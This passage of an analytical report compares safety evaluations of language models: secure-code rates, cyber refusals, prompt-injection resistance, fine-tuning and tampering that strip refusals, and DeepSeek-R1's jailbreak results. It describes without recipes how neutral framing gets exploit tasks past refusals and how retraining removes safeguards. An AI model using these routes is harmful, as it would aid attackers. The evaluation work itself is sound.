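Readers need both shares to interpret the gap between them. Suppose 60% of one model's programs work and 45% both work and pass the security test, while for another model the shares are 90% and 70%. The first model has the smaller gap, 15 points against 20, but a quarter of its working programs are insecure, compared with 22% of the second model's. The second model also writes far more programs that are both working and secure.

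In every family, the newest models wrote more working and secure code than the oldest, but no family closed the gap. Open weights made no consistent difference. All five open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was as wide as the one an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues had reported for Llama. That study found that the gap had narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. The newer results show that Llama was not representative of open models, although its result had seemed to count against them in general.

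The company can't assume this result applies to its own model. The smallest open model in the study has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the company's, and smaller versions usually wrote less secure code than the flagships. None of the 32 models tested was a customer's own fine-tune. Newer models weren't always more secure, and the newest proprietary ones made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. The risk from a given weakness also varied by language, with C the worst for most models, so a shop that writes its website in JavaScript needs the JavaScript results.

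This is one of the few tests on which the company can still compare its model with the GPT-4o of May 2024. OpenAI has shut that version down, but the researchers have published the programs it wrote and the results of running them. The company only has to run its own model on the same 119 tasks.

### Help for attackers

Refusals matter most when the user is the attacker, and even then the result depends on how the user asks. CAISI's private test of cyber safeguards has 30 requests for help with activities such as sabotage and developing malicious code, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

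CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model works as an agent and is given a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it. It has up to 300 messages to turn the flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks.

CAISI's explanation is that the model's safeguards respond to openly malicious framing. The bad purpose is explicit in the 30 requests, and GLM-5.2 has learned to recognize it. The exploit tasks are technical assignments that a defender might also set, for instance to find out how urgently a flaw needs fixing. Many cyber tasks are dual-use in this way, and the wording of a request may not show who will use the result.

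Framing is probably a large part of the answer, but the tests also differ in format. One asks for a single written reply, while the other involves a long series of small steps with software tools, none of which may look alarming. To separate the two causes, a tester could give the model the same exploit tasks with a criminal purpose stated at the start. The test also has only ten tasks, all involving the same piece of software. By the zero-failure bound, ten tasks without a refusal are compatible with a refusal rate as high as 26%.

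It is also debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused. A model that refuses all exploit work is less useful to people who defend software, and attackers may use another model instead. *CyberSecEval 2* was an early attempt to measure this loss of usefulness, using harmless requests that sound like attacks. Many models answered most of these and still rejected most unsafe requests, which suggests that the tradeoff is manageable for single questions. It is harder to manage for exploit development, where the harmless and harmful tasks can be identical. A provider that hosts its model can check who the customer is, but refusals trained into the weights can depend only on the conversation.

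An attacker needs a model that is capable as well as willing. On the full set of 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 21.4% of the possible steps towards a working attack, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.2 was therefore less capable, but the public can use its full ability, while the filters on the US models may block some of theirs. An eight-billion-parameter model might accept all ten tasks without making progress on any, and it would still score as badly as GLM-5.2 on a count of refusals.

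### Fine-tuning on cybersecurity data

A security firm that wants an in-house assistant may fine-tune an open model on material about malware, phishing and software flaws. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) tested the effects of such training by fine-tuning seven open models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers. The pairs are "pseudo-malicious", meaning they look like requests for attacks but are meant to teach legitimate security work. The models got better at security tasks but worse at resisting manipulation. Llama 3.1 8B's score for withstanding prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, where 1 is best.

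ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, checked the finding with a different testing tool, garak, on four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Safety fell in all four. Mistral 7B failed 9.1% of the prompt-injection tests before fine-tuning and 68.7% afterwards. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agent results above, because the classification both studies use also counts instructions typed by the user as prompt injection.

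The subject of the training data did not make the damage inevitable. ElZemity and colleagues also reworded the training pairs to include explicit safety precautions and ethical considerations. They report that models trained on the reworded pairs stayed technically useful and were as safe as before or safer. Similarly, in Meta SecAlign, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the success rate of attacks on InjecAgent from 53.8% to 0.5%. Because fine-tuning can greatly raise or lower a model's resistance to attacks, the company's before-and-after comparison should include injection tests even if its training data has nothing to do with security.

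### Matching the test to the claim

Each security claim the company might make when comparing its model with a reference model needs its own test, along with a second measurement to check that a good result is meaningful.

| Claim | Test that can support it | Report alongside |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses openly malicious cyber requests as often | The same requests, with the purpose stated, to both models | Refusals of legitimate security questions |
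| It gives attackers no more practical help | Long technical tasks with no stated malice | How far each model gets, as well as whether it refuses |
| It resists known injections as well | A fixed public list of attacks | Share of users' tasks completed |
| It is as hard to hijack | New attacks adapted to each model, with equal effort | Number of attempts and scenarios breached |
| Its code is as secure | Programs run against attack inputs | Share of programs that work, by language |
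| Fine-tuning did not weaken it | Any of the above, before and after | Scores of both versions |

The shop needs the fourth and sixth of these before it connects the assistant to its refund system. It should also assume that some attack will succeed, whichever model it buys, and limit the damage in advance. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from its decisions. If the software sends every refund above 20 dollars to a member of staff for approval, an attacker who plants a review can't get a larger refund without also fooling that person.

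## What changes when the weights are public

The refund limit works because the shop controls the software around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without that software. Suppose the company publishes its assistant's weights, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of harmful requests, the same share as GPT-4o. The company's score describes only the version it released, because a criminal who downloads the model can retrain it until it refuses almost nothing. A criminal who uses GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers still faces a model that refuses 98% of those requests.

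*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, lists what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, and people who have the weights can often reverse the trained refusals easily.

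Public weights matter less to the shop's customers than to everyone else. Customers reach the assistant only through the shop's website and can't change its weights, so tests with prompts still measure what it might tell them. An attacker can practise on a private copy first, which puts the shop at a disadvantage. But whoever publishes the weights has to consider everyone who might download them.

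### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence that safeguards can weaken without anyone attacking them, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers, with one pass through the data. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table gives the share rated 5.

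| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Llama 2 gave one seriously harmful response before it was fine-tuned on Alpaca and 53 afterward. A vendor that fine-tuned Llama 2 and quoted Meta's safety results for the original would have been describing a different model. GPT-4 makes mistakes as a judge, and fine-tuned checkpoints vary by chance, but increases of 12 to 26 percentage points in all five cases are hard to explain by judging errors or chance.

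Fraud was among the categories where safety weakened most consistently, along with malware, economic harm and political campaigning. Each category had only 30 prompts, so any single figure is rough, but the pattern recurred across both models and all the datasets. This is a problem for the maker of the shopping assistant, whose claim is about fraud.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget part of its safety training during fine-tuning, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped somewhat. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, 500 such examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 did no better. The researchers also deliberately tampered with both models, which raised the rates much further for very little money.

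### How well open models resist tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, two of them harmless fine-tuning and seven deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried up to 40 training settings. Among those that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help). Without the MMLU-Pro condition, some models became useless as well as compliant; Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 18%.

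No model withstood every kind of tampering, and at least one kind raised each model's score above 0.74. The models of seven or eight billion parameters without special defences all ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from an already poor 0.64 to 0.90, while Llama 3 8B, despite its extensive safety training, reached 0.88. So a large difference in refusals between two open models can almost vanish once someone has tampered with both, and a good score before release is a poor guide to what people can later do with the weights.

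Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues tested several and found that most made little difference. One lowered Llama 3 8B's worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Another cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened form of tampering, but failed against the full-strength version. Such a defence could still protect an honest developer whose data contains a few bad examples.

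The harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, to an average of 0.35 for Llama 3 8B. That figure is a worst case for developers who mean no harm, because the benchmark keeps the worst result among the settings it tries. The main results cover models of up to eight billion parameters, but smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar or higher scores. The study does not cover the safeguard of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which would leave less for anyone to extract.

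### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals of closed models as well as open ones. OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it and Llama 2 on harmless data, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safety. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload data and use the resulting model without having the weights. FAR.AI, the research organization behind *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and got detailed harmful instructions from it.

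*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Qi et al., Stanford HAI, 2024) argues that fine-tuning services bring hosted models much closer to open ones in risk, and that policymakers should worry less about the distinction. The paper is right that asking whether a model is open isn't enough, and it is more useful to ask what access a particular user has.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider can still do |
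|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The conversation | Filter, monitor, ban users, patch, withdraw |
| Fine-tuning service | The model's behaviour, through uploaded data | All of that, plus screen the data and test the result |
| Downloaded weights | Anything | Nothing about copies already made |

The second and third rows are not equivalent, though the brief could be read as saying they are. OpenAI's checks did not catch Qi and colleagues' harmful training data in 2023, but the researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI could change its service for every customer at once. Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Providers' checks can also flag legitimate research, as OpenAI's did when the Canadian researchers were testing GPT-4o-mini's safety.

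If the company compares its fine-tuned model with ordinary GPT-4o, only one of the two models has been customized. A customer choosing which model to customize needs to compare their safety after both have been fine-tuned on the same data.

### What open weights offer

With its own copy of the weights, the shop can run the model on its own machines, so its customers' messages never reach the model's developer. It can also keep one version for as long as it likes, which makes safety tests easier to repeat. AISI describes open models as a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate, whereas tests on GPT-4o (2024-05-13) have been hard to repeat since October. A tester who publishes results for an open model can name the exact files, and others can download them years later and run the same prompts.

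Public weights also let researchers examine the model's internals. Some kinds of safety research require this, including part of AISI's own work, and outsiders can't do that research on GPT-4o. The permanence of a released version is also a drawback, because a business that pins the version keeps its faults, and nobody can make other users install a safer one.

### Comparing capability instead of refusals

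If a determined person can remove the refusals, a refusal rate no longer measures the risk from that person. What matters then is how much the model can do to help once it has stopped refusing. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* proposes a simple measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions about hazardous knowledge that a model gets right, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers. Suppose a small model has 40% accuracy and 5% compliance, while a large one has 70% accuracy and 2% compliance. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the released models scores of 2% and 1.4%, so the large model looks safer. If someone raises compliance to 95% in both, the scores become 38% and 66.5%, and the large model is more dangerous.

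FAR.AI found this pattern in Llama 3 models from one billion to 405 billion parameters, using questions about hazardous chemistry. Larger models answered more questions correctly and complied readily once their safeguards were removed, so the gap between the released version and the version without safeguards grew with size. The measure is crude because its accuracy score comes from multiple-choice questions, which can be guessed, and its compliance score comes from only a subset of those questions, rewritten so that the model has to answer in its own words. Neither score shows whether a person could put the answers to use. But the finding does explain why an eight-billion-parameter model that refuses less than GPT-4o can still be less worrying in the hands of someone who wants to misuse it.

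### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough comparison of this kind that a developer has published is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which studies gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that developers had usually estimated the harm from an open model by reporting how often it refuses, which tests only the released version. So before the release, the researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could.

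OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. Then they trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text.

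They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that people could already download, from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for serious concern. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point above o3 on one, below it on three |
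| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3, and no clear gain over the released gpt-oss |
| Simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, for any model |

A model's score can be misleadingly low when it refuses to answer. On one biology test, which required written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. After retraining, it scored above the approximate baseline for human experts, though it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, removing refusals changed nothing because the released model had never refused those tasks. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses such as bad time management.

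Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

The argument is that gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, so gpt-oss is below High. The first premise is less secure than the abstract suggests. The retrained model did underperform o3 on OpenAI's own biology tests, but the two were about level on SecureBio's. The second premise depends on how far below High o3 was. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used. The judgement that o3 was below High therefore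 depended heavily on the fourth test, which involved finding mistakes in protocols.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check how far the model is from the High threshold, because the company has not published the scores that define it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's review was narrow and did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

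The researchers did not give the other open models the same retraining as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated them. This weakness in the comparison favours OpenAI's conclusion, because if the rivals could have done better, gpt-oss added even less than it appeared to. Underestimating gpt-oss itself is the more serious worry. The researchers concede that their training dataset was small, that their software tools were simple and that a better set-up might have got more out of the model. Because the weights will remain available, attackers can keep improving their methods for years.

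OpenAI had also reduced the biological material in the original training data, by about half for several datasets. This made no visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without the cut. Stricter filtering might still work.

### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

In a July 2026 study, AISI estimated how long open models take to match the capabilities of earlier closed models. It tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. Overall, AISI estimates that open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

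On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the frontier at release, so its lag on that test was longer than the headline range. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, which may have made them look slightly further behind than they are.

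Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but this did not stop the testers. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one run with a closed model, which may make a weaker model good enough.

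Later results show how quickly an estimate like this can become outdated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which its developer Moonshot announced in July, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI had reported the first closed model to do so. Someone could cite that one completion as evidence of a three-month lag, or cite the averages as evidence that the open model was still far behind.

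Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag for a newer open model, GLM-5.3, on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two closed models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. Nobody knows yet how long open models will take to do the same, and AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict how they would follow the year's largest jumps in capability.

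### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Both studies lead to the question of what a particular release adds. Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this idea and found that existing research was too thin to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. Applied to the company's eight-billion-parameter assistant, they might go like this:

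1. Specify the threat, such as a fraudster who downloads the weights and removes the refusals.
2. Describe the risk that exists anyway. The fraudster can already download the model that the company started from, and larger ones.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The company could compare its model with the original on the same fraud tasks, with refusals removed from both.
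5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against whatever the model adds.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

This company's release probably adds very little risk, unless the fine-tuning data taught the model something useful to criminals. That would be true even if the assistant did worse than GPT-4 on every refusal test. A much more capable open model could add a great deal of risk while refusing exactly the same requests as GPT-4.

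The framework is useful mainly because it requires people to name a baseline, and much of the disagreement about open models is over which baseline to use. The developer of an open model that trails the frontier by six months can say that closed models already do everything it does. But those models come with filters and account checks, and for some tasks the open model may be the first that anyone can use without them. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which makes sense only if the open release changes what attackers can do. OpenAI's study is open to a similar objection. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. The public could use o3 only with its safeguards on, so the true baseline may have been lower and the added risk higher.

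The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose developers agree to publish any model that scores at most three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology. The best open model scores 40, and experts think that 60 would be dangerous. If each release adds three points, the seventh will score 61 without any developer having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases like this can reach a dangerous level, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models.

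The seventh developer's argument is still reasonable, because withholding a model that is barely better than the sixth would protect almost nobody. The rule fails because it sets no limit on the total. A fixed ceiling would solve this if outsiders knew where it was, but they don't know where OpenAI's High threshold is. Developers could also compare each release with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025, as well as on the day before the release. Everyone could then see the total increase from the three-point steps.

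## A worked case: DeepSeek-R1 against GPT-4o

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. By September, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That month Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement contains a safety report that compares R1 with GPT-4o (2024-05-13) and several other models. DeepSeek concludes that R1 is about as safe as other frontier models and publishes enough detail for readers to check that conclusion.

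R1 is much larger than the company's eight-billion-parameter assistant, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek built it by further training an open base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 also had more safety training than most small fine-tunes get. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, but DeepSeek used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

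R1's percentages therefore can't predict how a small fine-tune would score. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1, which would be a closer match, but its safety report has no results for them. The method of checking also works for a small fine-tune, and so does the comparison between R1 and V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek trained from the same base and also tested. This is similar to comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, although V3 is not an earlier version of R1.

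### Three verdicts from one table

The safety report scores each model out of 100 on each of six public test sets and averages the six scores. DeepSeek ran HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer itself. It took the other four scores in April 2025 from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford.

DeepSeek reports HarmBench scores for its own models with and without the risk control system used in its hosted service. This system checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a message contains one, the system sends the conversation to V3 along with eleven safety standards, and retracts the answer if V3 finds a violation.

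| Scores averaged | R1 | GPT-4o | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six, with risk control | 95.0 | 92.2 | R1 safer |
| All six, with risk control off for HarmBench | 85.9 | 92.2 | GPT-4o safer |
| The five without HarmBench | 96.1 | 96.1 | Tie |

HarmBench determines which model has the higher average in every comparison. R1 scores 89.3 on it with risk control and 35.0 without, while GPT-4o scores 72.7. With risk control, R1's 16.6-point lead on HarmBench adds 2.8 points to its average across the six benchmarks, which equals its whole lead in the first row. The differences on the other five benchmarks are small and cancel out. R1 is 4.2 points ahead on Do-Not-Answer and 1.5 ahead on the Bias Benchmark for QA, but one to three points behind on the other three.

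The first row matters to someone who uses DeepSeek's own service, and the second to someone who downloads the weights. The tie in the third row is weak evidence of equal safety because the five sets are nearly saturated, with almost all scores above 94 for both models.

Even the second row may overstate the downloaded model's safety. DeepSeek gives only one Do-Not-Answer score for R1 and doesn't state whether risk control was on. It also counted any request that a risk control system blocked as a safe response. If the system blocked some of the Do-Not-Answer prompts, the average for the weights alone would be lower than 85.9.

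### Whether song lyrics explain the HarmBench score

A score of 35.0 means R1 failed on 65% of the HarmBench items. DeepSeek attributes the poor result to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If these questions explained all the failures, most readers would worry much less, since reciting a song is less harmful than helping someone commit fraud.

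The safety report doesn't give the number of copyright items or the total number of items, but the total was probably 300, because all ten HarmBench scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of items out of 300. They don't all fit the full set of 400 text items, where the scores nearest to GPT-4o's 72.7 would be 72.5 and 72.8. If the total was 300, the failures are as follows.

| Model, without DeepSeek's risk control | HarmBench score | Failures out of 300 |
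|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 99 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 126 |
| R1, reasoning shown | 35.0 | 195 |

HarmBench contains only 100 copyright items. Even if DeepSeek used all of them and R1 failed every one, 95 of R1's 195 failures would be on requests for other kinds of harm. GPT-4o had only 82 failures in total, so R1 did worse on the non-copyright items however many of GPT-4o's failures involved copyright. The same holds if DeepSeek used all 400 HarmBench items, since R1 would then have at least 160 non-copyright failures and GPT-4o at most about 109.

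DeepSeek's explanation works better for the version with hidden reasoning. That version failed on 126 items, and copyright could explain all but 26 of those failures. GPT-4o may have failed on anywhere from 0 to 82 of the other items, so we can't tell from these totals which model was safer on them. DeepSeek could show which was safer by publishing the results for each type of item.

The two R1 rows differ by 69 items. For many of these, the judge probably found something harmful in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Which row to use depends on what the user will see. A shop can hide the reasoning from its customers, but someone who runs the weights can always read it. According to the preprint, DeepSeek tried to make the reasoning safe too, by assessing the entire response for harmlessness during training.

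These scores also can't be compared with HarmBench results from other studies, because DeepSeek found a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unreliable as the judge and replaced it with GPT-4o (2024-11-20).

### A three-point difference on 1,120 questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 safety subcategories. It translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. The judge, again GPT-4o (2024-11-20), classified each answer as unsafe, a rejection, or a safe answer that responds to the question and points out the risks.

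| Model | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024-12-17) | 9.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024-05-13) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 60.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

Without risk control, R1 gave about 282 unsafe answers and GPT-4o about 246, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +6.7 points. The test therefore doesn't establish that R1 is less safe than GPT-4o on these questions, or that the two are equally safe. The tightest claim it supports is that R1 is at most about six points worse.

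The answers are not independent, though, because both models answered the same questions and half the questions are translations of the other half. In the extreme case where the translations add no information, the interval would be about −1.8 to +8.2. Nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate the correct interval without the label for each question.

The judge's errors could also be as large as the difference between the models. DeepSeek checked a sample of labels against human assessments and found that more than 95% agreed. If 5% were wrong, each model would have 56 wrong labels, but the models differ by only 36 unsafe answers. DeepSeek gives no separate error rates for R1 and GPT-4o. The judge was also a later snapshot of GPT-4o. If it labelled the earlier snapshot's answers more leniently than R1's, the true difference would be smaller than 3.2 points or even reversed, but DeepSeek reports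 no test for this.

Even if R1 is as safe as GPT-4o on this test, GPT-4o has the second-highest share of unsafe answers among the six models in the table without added risk control. Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, has a much lower share. DeepSeek itself describes GPT-4o and R1 without risk control as "relatively unsafe models". A developer who wanted a favourable comparison would have good reason to choose GPT-4o as the reference, and a customer who knew only that R1 had matched it would not know that Claude had half as many unsafe answers.

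The two configurations of R1 are easy to confuse when reading the results by category. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well. The results support this for R1 with risk control, where only 6.6% of answers in that category were unsafe. Without risk control, the figure was 28.9%, the highest of any model tested, compared with 22.5% for GPT-4o. The category covers 440 questions, including 40 on economic crimes. Those 40 matter most to the shop, but DeepSeek doesn't report them separately.

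### What the risk control system removes

Risk control cuts R1's rate of unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but raises its rejection rate by 21.7. If the system only retracts answers and both rows describe the same set of answers, the other five points were safe answers that it also retracted. It would then have retracted about 187 unsafe answers and 56 safe ones, so nearly one retraction in four removed an answer that the judge considered safe.

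This is a drawback, but perhaps an acceptable one, since all 1,120 questions concern sensitive subjects. The test has no set of harmless questions like those in XSTest, so it doesn't measure how often the system would interfere with ordinary customers. It could do so whenever an innocent message contains a listed keyword. DeepSeek deserves credit for reporting unsafe answers and rejections separately here, which it didn't do for the public test sets.

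It combined them again in a test of 9,330 questions translated into 50 languages. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none. GPT-4o scored 75.2% of the available points, R1 without risk control 74.2%, and R1 with it 85.9%. But a program that rejected every question would score 80%, more than GPT-4o. Much of R1's gain from risk control may come from the four points given for each rejection.

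The average across languages also hides variation. In French, R1 without risk control scored 75.1 and GPT-4o scored 79.3, a wider gap than the one point overall. GPT-4o scored lower than R1 in some other languages, such as Tibetan, where it scored 51.0 and R1 scored 82.2. There were fewer than 200 questions per language on average, so small gaps in a single language may be due to chance, but the Tibetan gap is too large for that.

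### R1 under jailbreaks

DeepSeek then combined questions from its own test at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates and judged the answers in the same three classes.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
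| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The difference between R1 and GPT-4o grows from 3.2 points when people ask plainly to 55.5 when they use a known jailbreak. No plausible sampling error or judge bias could produce a difference that large. Anyone who downloads R1 gets a model that is close to GPT-4o in safety on plain requests but far less safe under the jailbreak.

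The lack of a risk control system, which is DeepSeek's explanation for why open models do worse under jailbreaks, can't be the main reason for R1's result. Qwen2.5 is also open, and its rate was about the same as GPT-4o's. Without risk control, V3 was only six points worse than GPT-4o. R1 and V3 share a base model, so the most likely cause of the 49.5-point difference between them is the training DeepSeek gave R1 afterwards. The judge may also have seen R1's reasoning, as it did in one of the HarmBench rows. DeepSeek doesn't report a jailbreak result with the reasoning hidden.

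Independent researchers had found the same pattern months earlier. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that R1, which displays its reasoning, was riskier than V3. It also found considerable differences between Chinese and English. DeepSeek's own test can't show these differences because it pools the two languages. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3 and discusses whether reasoning training is responsible. A company that fine-tunes a small model to reason should therefore run jailbreak tests before and after training, even if the model still refuses plain harmful requests as often as it did before.

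Under jailbreaks, risk control reduced R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, lower than any of the rival models. But it did so mostly by rejecting the question, and only 8.4% of the responses were safe answers. It removed about 95% of the unsafe answers under jailbreaks, compared with 66% for plain questions. This may be because the instructions to V3 include a specific warning about attempts to manipulate the model, or because the jailbreak text triggers the keyword list more often. However, all the jailbreaks were fixed templates, and none was adapted to the system.

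### CAISI's 94% and 8%

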